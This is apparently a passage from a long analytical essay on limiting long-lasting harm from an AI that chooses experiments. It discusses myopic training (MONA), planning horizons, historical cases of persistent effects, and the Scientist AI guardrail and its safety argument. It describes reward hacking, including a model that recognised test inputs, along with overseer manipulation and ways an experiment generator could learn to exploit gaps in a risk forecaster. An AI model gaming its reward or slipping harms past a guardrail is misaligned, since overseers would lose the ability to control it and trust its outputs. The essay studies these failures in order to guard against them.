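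Few dispute Ngo's remaining objection, that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking, because a trained system can acquire aims that its training never directly rewarded. *MONA* accepts this and claims only to remove an incentive. The objection matters less for a planner such as COPEx, because its designers can read its horizon from the formula it maximises. It matters more when a neural network learns to propose experiments, because the designers know which signal trained the network but not how it reaches its proposals.

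### Better decisions from an inaccurate model

A short planning horizon can also lead to better decisions for reasons unrelated to hacking. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the planning horizon from the evaluation horizon, which is how far ahead people count results when they judge the system's performance. The designer can choose the planning horizon but not the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem, and the best choice can be shorter than the evaluation horizon.

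This is true if the system's model of the world is exact. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study how much performance a shorter horizon loses in that case. But most systems estimate their models from limited data, and a planner with a long horizon can choose an elaborate strategy that works only because of errors in the model. A short horizon reduces this problem, called overfitting, by leaving fewer strategies to choose from.

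Jiang and colleagues express both horizons as discount factors. A factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0 means one. They hold the rewards fixed and count the strategies that could be optimal under some model of how the world changes. At $\gamma=0$, only one strategy can be optimal if no two actions tie for the highest reward in any state. The number never falls as $\gamma$ rises. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible strategies can be optimal when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

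They then prove a bound on the planning loss, the value that a system gives up compared with perfect planning. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ and $\gamma$ are the discount factors for evaluation and planning, respectively. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, *n* is the number of observations of each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of strategies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, which shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with the planning horizon and shrinks with more data.

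Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation factor of 0.99. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed well below 0.99 even with the largest data sets. COPEx's weaker results at its longest planning horizon fit the same pattern.

In the extreme case of $\gamma=0$, the aquifer planner considers only one step, so its choice does not depend on its model of how the world changes afterward. Errors in that model can't mislead it, but it also can't act on a correct forecast that the microbe will spoil the water. If people judge the experiment over decades, they will count this harm, which the planner ignored.

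### How large one step can be

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised its test inputs and returned the expected answers, a hack that takes only one step. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that people can usually detect and prevent such hacks more easily than multi-step ones.

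*MONA* therefore advises designers to keep each step safely smaller than one that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. In the interview with Filan, Lindner recommended the largest step in which the system could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people could not recover from. Larger steps allow better strategies, so designers have a reason to go up to the limit, but they may not know where it is. For a highly capable system, a safe step might be very small.

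Software often has a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, but experiments vary widely in size. A short laboratory test, a month-long field release, and a single experiment that releases ten microbes at ten sites would each count as one step. A planning horizon of one allows all three because it limits only the number of steps, not what each step can do.

Dividing experiments into shorter steps helps in some cases. If the group added the dye in small daily doses and decided each morning whether to continue, it could stop at the first sign of trouble. The same schedule would do little to contain the microbe, because the first dose may establish a population that sustains itself. To apply the rule, a group would have to ask how much harm an experiment could do before anyone could stop it. BoMAI combines a short horizon with a sealed room, which physically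 limits what a step can affect. A field release can't be sealed off in this way.

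## Why effects outlast a one-step plan

A system that plans one step ahead is free to spoil the water. To see whether planning further ahead would prevent this, suppose the aquifer group runs one of its three tests this season and has time next season only for test D, which measures how fast the pollution travels and should yield 1.5 bits. Suppose also that the gains add, so D yields 1.5 bits whichever test comes first. (Real tests usually overlap, and the second then yields less.) The table gives each first test's score in bits, with the winner in bold.

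| First test | Planning one step ahead | Planning two steps ahead, if the microbe ruins D | Planning two steps ahead, if D still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, laboratory column | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B, dye | 1.2 | **2.7** | 2.7 |
| C, microbe | **2.0** | 2.0 | **3.5** |

With a planning horizon of two, the choice depends on what the microbe does to test D. If the microbe ruins D, the dye followed by D is worth 2.7 bits and the microbe only 2.0, so the system picks the dye. If D still works, the microbe followed by D is worth 3.5 bits, so the system releases the microbe.

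Harm to the drinking water counts in neither case. The longer horizon protects the aquifer only as a place to run test D, and only if the microbe is likely enough to ruin that test. The microbe is initially worth 0.8 bits more than the dye, so the AI would choose the dye only if the microbe's chance of ruining D, which is worth 1.5 bits, were above 53%. If the microbe ruined D only in the 2 in 100 cases where it does lasting harm, the expected loss would be 0.03 bits. Even that overstates the loss, because the harm takes about five years to show and the group will have finished D long before then.

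Counting more future tests would lower the score of a plan that ruins an aquifer, but the system would still value the aquifer only as a test site. It might even favour leaving the pollution in place, since a clean aquifer has nothing to trace. A cap of one step removes even the accidental protection that future tests give the aquifer, because D drops out of the score. This drawback must be weighed against the manipulation the cap prevents.

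A one-step planner can account for effects on the water if its score includes them. If designers subtract 100 bits times the probability of lasting harm from each test's score, the dye falls to 1.19 bits and the microbe to zero, so the system chooses the dye without planning further ahead. Any weight above about 40 bits gives the same choice. Designers can change which effects the system scores without changing how many experiments it plans, and vice versa. Scoring lasting harm requires a forecast of it, however, and such forecasts have a mixed record.

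Four mechanisms can make an experiment's effects outlast the plan behind it. The historical cases below all had human planners. They are well known because their outcomes were surprising, so they cannot be used to estimate how often effects outlast plans.

### Persistence

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, was meant to show the effects of such explosions. The bomb's radioactive debris gave off fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them in a belt around the planet. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) reports that radiation in part of this belt stayed up to ten times above its natural level for well over a year, and that instruments could detect traces for several years. *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear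 bomb in space* (Gutierrez, 2021) says the belt lasted ten years or more. The two figures may differ because they use different definitions of a trace, which is again the problem of choosing a tolerance.

The belt damaged satellites that had nothing to do with the test. Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, counts seven satellites lost within months, mostly because radiation wore out their solar cells. One was Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion. It received a radiation dose about 100 times larger than expected.

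Before the test, critics abroad feared that the explosion would destroy the natural radiation belts, which the physicist James Van Allen had discovered only four years earlier. Two months before the test, Kennedy joked in *The President's News Conference* (1962) that "Van Allen says it's not going to affect the belt, and it's his!" He added that officials were examining whether a disturbed belt would hamper scientific discovery. The same kind of concern protects the aquifer when the microbe would ruin test D. But according to Time magazine, Van Allen and other American scientists predicted that any added radiation near the Earth would disappear within a few days.

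The Argus tests had provided some evidence. In 1958, the United States exploded three small weapons at high altitude, and the belts they produced lasted between three weeks and a month. Gombosi and colleagues think that natural magnetic storms probably shortened the lives of the first two. Anyone extrapolating from Argus would therefore have started from durations that were too short. Starfish Prime also had more than 800 times the yield of each Argus bomb.

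Early measurements after the explosion could also mislead. At first the radiation fell quickly, at rates that suggested a lifetime of months at most. By the end of 1964, the remaining radiation was fading with a time constant (the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value) of up to two years. The decline slowed because electrons lasted longer in some regions than in others, and the short-lived ones disappeared first. A group that measured a contaminant's decline for a few months and assumed the rate would continue could likewise underestimate how long the contaminant would last.

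Planning fewer steps would not have prevented any of this, because the whole belt came from one explosion. A longer plan might have helped by accounting for the data lost when satellites were damaged, but only with a better forecast. Under a score that counted only information, the belt could also have been a benefit. Physicists had a rare chance to study how the magnetic field loses trapped particles after a sudden injection of electrons, and the long decay gave them more to observe.

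A lasting effect can still be reversible. Gutierrez describes a design by Geoff Reeves, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a satellite that would use radio waves to push trapped particles down into the atmosphere. Reeves expects it could clear a belt like Starfish Prime's in a couple of weeks. Nobody had such a device in 1962, and even with one, other satellites would have needed protection until it finished.

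### Self-propagation

The radiation belt weakened over time, but an organism that reproduces can have a larger effect every year. In the 1950s, the Brazilian government asked the geneticist Warwick Kerr to breed a honeybee that would make more honey in the tropics. According to *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* (Athayde, Stepp and Ballester, 2016), Kerr brought 36 African queens to a research station in the state of São Paulo in 1956 and crossed them with European bees. The hives had queen excluders, barriers that let worker bees through but keep the queen inside. In October 1957, a local beekeeper removed the excluders, and 26 queens escaped into the nearby forest with small swarms.

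The bees' descendants bred with the European honeybees already living in the Americas and often outcompeted them. *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry* (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hybrids advanced by 300 to 500 kilometres a year and covered much of the Americas in under 50 years. They reached southern Texas in 1990, and attempts to control them mostly failed.

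Cold winters seem to have stopped the spread of African ancestry in bees, which people could not do. Calfee and colleagues sequenced bees from California and Argentina and found that African ancestry declines at almost the same latitude in both, about 32 degrees from the equator, even though the northern bees had travelled more than five times as far from São Paulo. If the bees had run out of time to spread, the two limits should be at similar distances from São Paulo. A climate barrier explains the pattern much better, but Calfee and colleagues could not identify which feature of the climate matters most.

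Reproduction also makes the size of a release less important. If a population multiplies by a factor *r* each year, a release *k* times smaller delays its growth by

$$\Delta t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

If a microbe doubled every month, for instance, making the dose a thousand times smaller would delay the population's growth to any given size by about ten months. The formula leaves out the possibility that a very small population dies out by chance. Reducing the dye dose by the same factor would leave a thousandth as much dye in the water.

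The escape had both good and bad consequences, and whether it was for the worse depends on who is asked and where they live. The hybrids defend their nests more aggressively, which has caused problems for beekeepers and public health, but they also cope better with a mite that kills many European colonies. Athayde and colleagues found that honey from these bees had become the most successful product that communities in Brazil's Xingu Indigenous Park made for sale, involving about 24 villages. The change to which bees live in the Americas looks permanent, which would make its consequence horizon infinite.

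The breeders planned several steps ahead. *A variant reference data set for the Africanized honeybee, Apis mellifera* describes the first crosses as a base population for later selection. A programme that counted only the value of its first cross might have found the import less attractive, but this would have prevented the escape only by luck. A single cross could also be very informative, and it would have needed the same queens in the same hives. The bees escaped after one person removed the queen excluders that kept them in. Nobody had planned the escape, so a limit on the number of planned steps could not have ruled it out.

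### Late discovery

Some lasting effects are hard to stop because nobody is monitoring them. In 1971, a team led by the biologist Eviatar Nevo moved five pairs of Italian wall lizards from Pod Kopište, a Croatian islet in the Adriatic, to nearby Pod Mrčaru, where the Dalmatian wall lizard lived. The team also moved five pairs of the Dalmatian species to Pod Kopište, according to *Sex-specific behavioral flexibility in rapid adaptation to a new environment* (Glogoški, Gojak and colleagues, 2025). Nevo and colleagues published their work in 1972.

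*Rapid large-scale evolutionary divergence in morphology and performance* (Herrel, Huyghe and colleagues, 2008) reports on visits to the islets twice a year for three years, starting in 2004. The Dalmatian lizard had died out on Pod Mrčaru. After about 30 generations, the descendants of the ten newcomers had larger heads and stronger bites. Plants made up 34% of their food in spring and 61% in summer, compared with 4 to 7% on the islet they came from. Traps caught them at five times the rate on that islet, and they no longer seemed to defend territories.

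They also had valves in the gut that slow food and help microbes digest plant fibre. Fewer than 1% of known lizard and snake species have such valves, and nobody had reported them in this species before. A list of tracked outcomes drawn up in 1971 would probably have included which lizards survived, since the experiment was about competition between the two species, but it would hardly have included gut valves.

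The cause of the physical changes is still partly unknown. In *Genetic depletion does not prevent rapid evolution in island‐introduced lizards*, Sherpa, Paris and colleagues (2023) compared the lizards' DNA and found only a handful of places with large differences between the islets. Either a few genes have large effects, or much of the change is a direct response to the new diet, with little genetic evolution. The difference matters because a direct response might reverse if the diet changed back.

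The extinction is more serious, though local. The Dalmatian lizard still lives elsewhere on the eastern Adriatic coast, so people could bring it back to Pod Mrčaru. They would presumably have to remove the Italian lizards first, which would destroy the population that has made the islet famous among biologists.

Planning fewer steps would have changed nothing here, since moving the lizards was already a single step. A cap on planning steps might even delay the discovery of such effects. A return visit is a separate experiment and has to compete with others. If no current theory predicts a change, the expected information gain from returning is close to zero, so a system that ranks visits by that measure will keep going elsewhere.

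The microbe raises the same problem on a shorter timescale. If the group released it at a new site every year, about five sites would have it before any harm could appear at the first. Similarly, many patients may take a drug before a delayed side effect appears.

### Knowledge that nobody can withdraw

An experiment's result may last longer than anything else it produces. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses that term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed, such as a blueprint, or just a general idea that a skilled person could develop. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others more likely to succeed at it. Drawing attention to published facts can also add to the danger, because a malicious person no longer has to search for them.

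Secrecy works best before anyone else knows there is a secret. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because they suggest that the idea is valuable. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom considers rather dull, it became a bestseller. A group can keep an unpublished result secret, but once the result has spread, no later action can reliably make it secret again.

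This mechanism is a problem for a system that selects experiments by information, because the lasting effect is what it selects for. Expected information gain measures the amount of information, regardless of its use. A test that revealed how to keep a microbe alive in almost any groundwater would help people clean up pollution, but it would also help anyone who wanted to contaminate a well, and neither use would change its score. Containing the experiment wouldn't solve the problem. The laboratory column has a consequence horizon of zero if all the tracked outcomes are in the aquifer, but its result could still circulate indefinitely.

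If the tracked outcomes included human knowledge, every successful experiment would have an infinite horizon, and a rule against long horizons would forbid science. A usable list of outcomes would have to be narrower and cover, for example, how easily a small group could contaminate a water supply. Bostrom catalogues possible harms but does not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Most groundwater research presumably adds very little to such dangers.

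A one-step limit removes the system's incentive to approach a dangerous result in stages, but a single experiment can still produce one. The limit also applies only to the system, so anyone who reads the result can plan as many further steps as they like.

### The value of waiting

These cases suggest a simple rule of postponing what nobody can undo, which economists have justified precisely. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a natural area that a society could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and people will know more about its costs and benefits later. The paper shows that the expected benefit of developing now must also cover the loss of the chance to decide later with better information, even for a decision maker who does not mind risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*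 (1974) reaches a similar conclusion and calls it the irreversibility effect. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

The aquifer example shows how this works if the outcomes have values as well as probabilities. Suppose that the microbe does 1 unit of good if it is harmless and 20 units of damage if it is harmful, and that each year of delay reduces the value of any outcome by 5%. Releasing it now is worth

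$$0.98\times1-0.02\times20=0.58$$

Now suppose that researchers elsewhere will establish within a year whether the microbe is harmful. If the group waits, it can release the microbe only if it proves harmless, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. The group should therefore wait, even though an immediate release has a positive expected value.

A planner who forgot the news was coming would value waiting at only 0.95 × 0.58, or 0.55, and would release the microbe at once. Economists call the difference of 0.38 (0.93 − 0.55) quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when information will arrive in time to improve it.

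A planner can give weight to the value of waiting only if it counts later decisions. With a planning horizon of one, waiting scores zero because it achieves nothing in the current step, so any test with a positive score beats it. Capping the horizon therefore removes the incentive to leave later decisions open as well as the incentive to manipulate them. Someone else has to account for the value of waiting, either through the score for the current step or through a rule that the system cannot override.

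### When only the irreversible act yields the information

The calculation assumed that the information would arrive whether or not the group acted. Two 1984 papers, A. Myrick Freeman's *The Quasi-Option Value of Irreversible Development* and Jon Miller and Frank Lad's *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions*, questioned that assumption. If the information comes from the irreversible act itself, the case for waiting can weaken or reverse.

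The case for waiting weakens if only a release can show whether the microbe is harmful. The group then learns nothing by waiting a year and faces the same gamble, worth 0.55 instead of 0.58, so it has no reason to wait.

For the reversal, suppose the damage would be 60 units instead of 20. A release is now worth 0.98 − 1.2 = −0.22, so a group with one aquifer should never make it. But suppose that the group looks after ten aquifers that are so alike that the microbe is harmful in all of them or in none. It could release the microbe in one, wait five years for any harm to show, and treat the other nine only if the water stayed clean. The whole plan is worth

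$$-0.22+9\times0.95^5\times0.98\approx6.6$$

The first release would not be worthwhile without the information it provides. Here the quasi-option value favours the irreversible act.

This is a serious challenge to any blanket rule against irreversible experiments, especially for a system that seeks information. Starfish Prime is a partial example. Gutierrez reports that the test helped the United States learn to detect nuclear explosions in space, which made a ban on them more realistic. The nuclear powers involved signed one the following year. Much of this might have been learned from a smaller explosion with less damage, but the Argus tests had not shown how long a large belt would last.

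However, the reversal depends on conditions that the microbe may not meet. First, the 2 in 100 chance must reflect uncertainty about the microbe itself, which all ten sites share. If it reflects separate bad luck at each site, a clean result in the first aquifer is almost no evidence about the other nine. Second, the question must be one that no reversible test can answer. The microbe would yield 2.0 bits about how pollution moves, but the dye followed by test D yields 2.7 bits about that without releasing anything that lasts. Only the question of whether the microbe itself is harmful might require a release, and a trial in a sealed tank could settle part of that.

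The effect must also stay in the aquifer where the group releases the microbe. If the microbe could travel between aquifers, the first release might determine the outcome for all ten before anyone had learned anything, as the escape of 26 queens did for beekeepers thousands of kilometres away. Adding up the ten aquifers also hides a question of fairness, because the people who drink from the first one bear the initial risk while most of the expected benefit goes to people who drink from the other nine.

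## Forecasting long-term harm and blocking experiments

To reject the microbe in time, the aquifer group needs a forecast of the microbe's effects, but the system that ranks the tests does not have to make it. In one arrangement, that system scores each test only by how much the group should learn from the next result. A separate check, the guardrail, estimates each test's probability of causing harm over a longer period and blocks any test above a threshold. The group then runs the best test that remains. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and a long enough forecast, the guardrail blocks the microbe (2 in 100) and passes the dye (1 in 10,000). The group loses 0.8 bits of information by running the dye test instead of the microbe test.

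This division keeps the main benefit of a short planning horizon, which is that the selector gains nothing by steering the group towards later tests. The forecaster looks years ahead but proposes nothing. However, the forecaster must not gain from how the future turns out. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI trained to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. Such a forecaster might prefer a dead aquifer to a living one, because a dead one is easier to forecast.

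### The Scientist AI guardrail

In their proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of system for both jobs, so that one instance generates experiments and another screens them. The screening has three steps:

1. The guardrail generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if this probability is above a threshold.

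Suppose the rule is "do no lasting harm to the groundwater". If this means the water must stay fit to drink, the microbe has a 2% chance of violating it. If it means no new species may settle in the aquifer, the microbe will almost certainly violate it, because the test requires the microbe to survive underground. A guardrail that considers both interpretations outputs a probability near 100%.

This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous rule, but it makes the strictest plausible interpretation decisive. The guardrail would also block a microbe that broke down a pollutant and did nothing else. What gets blocked therefore depends heavily on which interpretations count as plausible.

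After a rejection, the group could fall back on a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, or people could decide. Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to reject requests with nearly impossible premises. If a proposal assumed that the microbe would die within a week when this was practically impossible, the harm estimated under that assumption could be meaningless. If an answer might contain dangerous knowledge, a second instance can judge whether showing it to people would cause harm, without changing the answer.

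Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, though they admit these are not perfectly reliable. Igoe and colleagues found that frontier models' probabilities are poorly calibrated. This is a reason for caution, since a threshold of 1 in 1,000 is useless if the estimates are off by a factor of fifty.

### The 2026 safety argument

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replaced the simple threshold on harm with a limit on how much harm an answer adds. Designers choose a harmful event *H*, and the guardrail compares its log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without the answer:

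$$\Delta=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release the answer})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{abstain})\Big]_+$$

Here *Q* is the predictor's probability, and the bracket with a plus sign turns negative values into zero. The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. In the aquifer example, the answer would be a recommendation to run a particular test.

The comparison keeps the guardrail from attributing harm to an answer if the harm would have happened anyway. It also relies on abstaining being the cautious choice, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If the pollution were moving towards a drinking-water well, doing nothing would also be risky, and the group would need a different threshold.

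Log-odds measure relative change, which can give awkward results. The table extends the aquifer example by assuming that other causes may spoil the water independently of any test. It shows how much each test then adds to the log-odds of harm.

| Chance of harm without a test | Added by the dye | Added by the microbe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 3.06 |
| 20% | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.040 |

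A threshold of 0.1 blocks the microbe in the cleanest aquifer and allows it in the other two. The microbe in the aquifer with a 20% background risk and the dye in the cleanest aquifer raise the log-odds of harm by about the same amount, but the microbe adds 160 times as much probability of harm. A designer who cares about the number of spoiled aquifers should therefore also limit the added probability.

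The guardrail can be no more reliable than its predictor. Developers may not reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether through the training objective, the updates or the choice of which saved version to deploy. They may record what happened after deployment, but only as ordinary data for a later training run. A predictor would therefore not lose reward for slowing research by reporting high risks.

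Training might still produce a predictor that underestimates harm by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set limit compared with never answering. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

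This bound comes from sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, so the overall share is too.

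The case for safety depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because no training signal points towards harm. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversation turns per user. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can directly compute either factor for a real system. Researchers could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

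This argument works poorly for the aquifer, because a single wrong approval is enough to release the microbe. At the same illustrative error rate, 1 in 100 predictors make this mistake. The theorem still holds, but its bound now gives little assurance. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, or that would require a very large error. This is a serious restriction for an AI that selects experiments, because many irreversible experiments need only one approval.

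LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind Scientist AI, lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor as further exclusions. A laboratory that automatically ran every approved experiment would probably be one of these larger systems.

The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most here. The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. If nothing in the data indicated that the microbe could spoil the water, a predictor that approved the microbe would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. Their argument is mainly about hidden goals in the predictor and does not establish how good its long-term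 forecasts are.

### How far ahead the forecast should look

The 2026 definition of a harmful event has no time limit. *H* can be any true-or-false statement about the world that the designers choose. The examples, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, have no dates, but designers can include one. Elsewhere, the paper gives the statement that it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030 as a valid example. The designers can therefore choose a forecast of any length.

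That choice can decide which test the group runs. In the aquifer example, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000:

| Period the forecast covers | Estimated chance that the microbe causes harm | Guardrail's decision | Test the group runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | About zero | Pass | C, the microbe |
| Ten years | 2 in 100 | Block | B, the dye |

Both forecasts are correct. The harm takes about five years to appear, so a one-year forecast doesn't include it. Lowering the threshold for blocking an experiment doesn't help, because the estimated harm in the first year is about zero.

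Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate an earlier guardrail with a rule that scores harm only on the state immediately after an action, though they also allow other rules. If a microbe were released into an aquifer, the next state would be clean water with a living microbe in it. The rule would flag that state only if people had already classed it as harmful.

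Chess programmers faced a similar problem half a century ago. A program usually cannot search to the end of a game, so it stops after a certain number of moves and scores the position. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting errors the horizon effect. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, explained that anything the scoring function cannot detect when the search stops does not exist for the program. A function that only counts pieces can score a position as equal when one side is about to capture the other's queen.

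ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's thesis. Any human player can see that Black's pawns will trap and capture a white bishop, but early programs looked only about three half-moves ahead. Such a program may sacrifice pawns to delay the capture until after its search ends, score the bishop as saved, and so lose the pawns as well as the bishop.

A guardrail with a fixed forecast period can have a similar side effect. If it forecasts one year ahead, it blocks tests that do harm within a year but passes those that do harm later, so a larger share of the remaining harms are slow. If the experiment generator also learns from which proposals pass, it may drift towards proposing experiments with slow harms without anyone intending it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem the related danger that the agent proposing actions might learn to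 find loopholes in the risk estimate.

The usual remedy in chess is to keep searching until the position is quiet, meaning no dramatic change is imminent. Berliner found that programs with a maximum depth made arbitrary errors even when they had a procedure for this. He proposed a stricter requirement, that everything the scoring function measures must settle before the search stops. A search that continues only until captures end, for example, can stop just before a pawn becomes a queen.

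For experiments, the equivalent is to extend the forecast until the probability of harm has stopped rising for every tracked outcome. Forecast water quality would stay flat for the first two years after the microbe's release, so a program that relied on a flat forecast alone would wrongly treat the aquifer as stable. The forecaster has to consider the mechanism and extend the forecast for as long as the living population could still change the water.

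A situation can be quiet without having returned to the baseline, just as a chess position can be quiet after one side has lost its queen. The microbe may survive forever, and so have an infinite consequence horizon, but if its probability of causing harm levels off at 2 in 100, the forecast can stop there. If the probability never levels off, or the forecast becomes too uncertain to tell, blocking the test or referring it to people would be safer than ending the forecast at an arbitrary date.

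Longer forecasts depend more heavily on the model, and they can weaken a guardrail based on log-odds because they leave more time for other causes to do harm. Over a century, the aquifer might have a 50% chance of being ruined anyway, and the microbe would then add only 0.04 to the log-odds. A designer who extended the forecast to catch the microbe's harm could therefore end up approving the microbe. Limiting the added probability instead of the added log-odds avoids this, as does defining *H* narrowly enough to exclude harm from other causes.

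### A veto or a penalty

A group can also subtract forecast harm from a test's score instead of blocking the test, as with the earlier penalty of 100 bits times the probability of lasting harm. But enough information can outweigh the penalty. A test as risky as the microbe would beat the dye's score of 1.19 if it yielded more than 3.19 bits, whereas a veto set at a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting harm would block it however much information it yielded.

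A veto, on the other hand, treats all risks below its threshold the same. Suppose one test yields 1.20 bits with no risk and another yields 1.21 bits with a 9 in 10,000 chance of lasting harm. A system that relies only on the veto picks the riskier test because it yields 0.01 bits more. The penalty reduces that test's score to 1.12, so the system picks the safe one. Designers can use both, with the veto to exclude tests above the threshold and the penalty to rank the rest.

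A penalty for long-term harm could turn a one-step planner back into a long-range optimiser, depending on how designers build the penalty. If they apply it when harm actually occurs, the water's quality in five years becomes part of the score. By the reasoning in *MONA* about control incentives, the system could then gain by influencing the water or the instruments that measure it. If the penalty is a forecast that the guardrail fixes before the choice, nothing that happens later can change the score. The system can still gain by finding tests whose harm the forecaster underestimates. This is a real weakness, but exploiting it doesn't require long-range planning.

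It also matters whether the penalty covers all harm or only the harm an experiment adds. Suppose other pollution has a 1% chance of spoiling the aquifer. A fourth test would yield only 0.5 bits, but it would alarm the nearby town into closing a factory, which would remove that risk. If the system subtracts 100 bits times the total probability of harm, the dye scores about 0.19 and the fourth test scores 0.5. The system then chooses an experiment for its effect on local politics, which nobody asked it to influence, even though its planning horizon is still one.

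If the penalty counts only increases in harm, the dye scores 1.19 and wins. The bracket with a plus sign in the 2026 formula also gives the system no credit for lowering the probability of harm. A veto gives the system even less reason to steer the future, because the forecast doesn't affect a test's ranking once the test has passed.

The objection therefore holds for some penalties, which can lead a one-step system to choose actions for their distant effects. A penalty that is set in advance and applies to added harm avoids most of this problem.

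### Where far-sighted approval comes from

The approval in *MONA* is also a long-term judgement inside a one-step score, and somebody has to supply it. The paper describes six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do so. This is one of the safest methods, but it limits the AI to plans that the overseer could carry out.
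2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues the task. The overseer only has to recognise a good step, and the researchers expect this to be the right method in many cases.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market or a research team. More strategies become possible, but the predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that the AI would get it by cheating.
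4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and bases approval on the reward obtained. The AI can then gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator. This gives up most of the safety benefit, although the AI has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. The overseer lets the AI finish the task in the real world and calculates approval from the final reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. No safety benefit remains.

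Basing approval on outcomes let reward hacking return in the loan experiment, but the order of the list is otherwise based mostly on reasoning about incentives. The researchers leave comparing the methods in a realistic setting to future work.

For the aquifer, the last method would mean waiting five years or more to judge each test, so the group would be more tempted to use a simulator. If a ten-year simulation of water and microbes includes no later decisions by the AI or the overseer, it differs from the riskier methods, though it may look like one of them. Such a simulation estimates physical effects, and the AI cannot raise its score by coordinating with anyone's future actions.

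The difference disappears if the simulation assumes that the group will notice any trouble and clean it up. The AI could then gain by proposing tests that merely look easy to clean up. A guardrail should therefore forecast harm without assuming that the group will notice it and clean it up, unless the group has already shown that it can.

### Harms outside the model

A forecaster can miss a harm because its probabilities are poor, or because none of its theories includes the cause. In an earlier paper (2024), Bengio and colleagues tried to guarantee safety when nobody knows which theory is true. They compared the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. The committee may outvote that member if it averages its forecasts, but it cannot underestimate the risk if it uses the highest forecast of harm.

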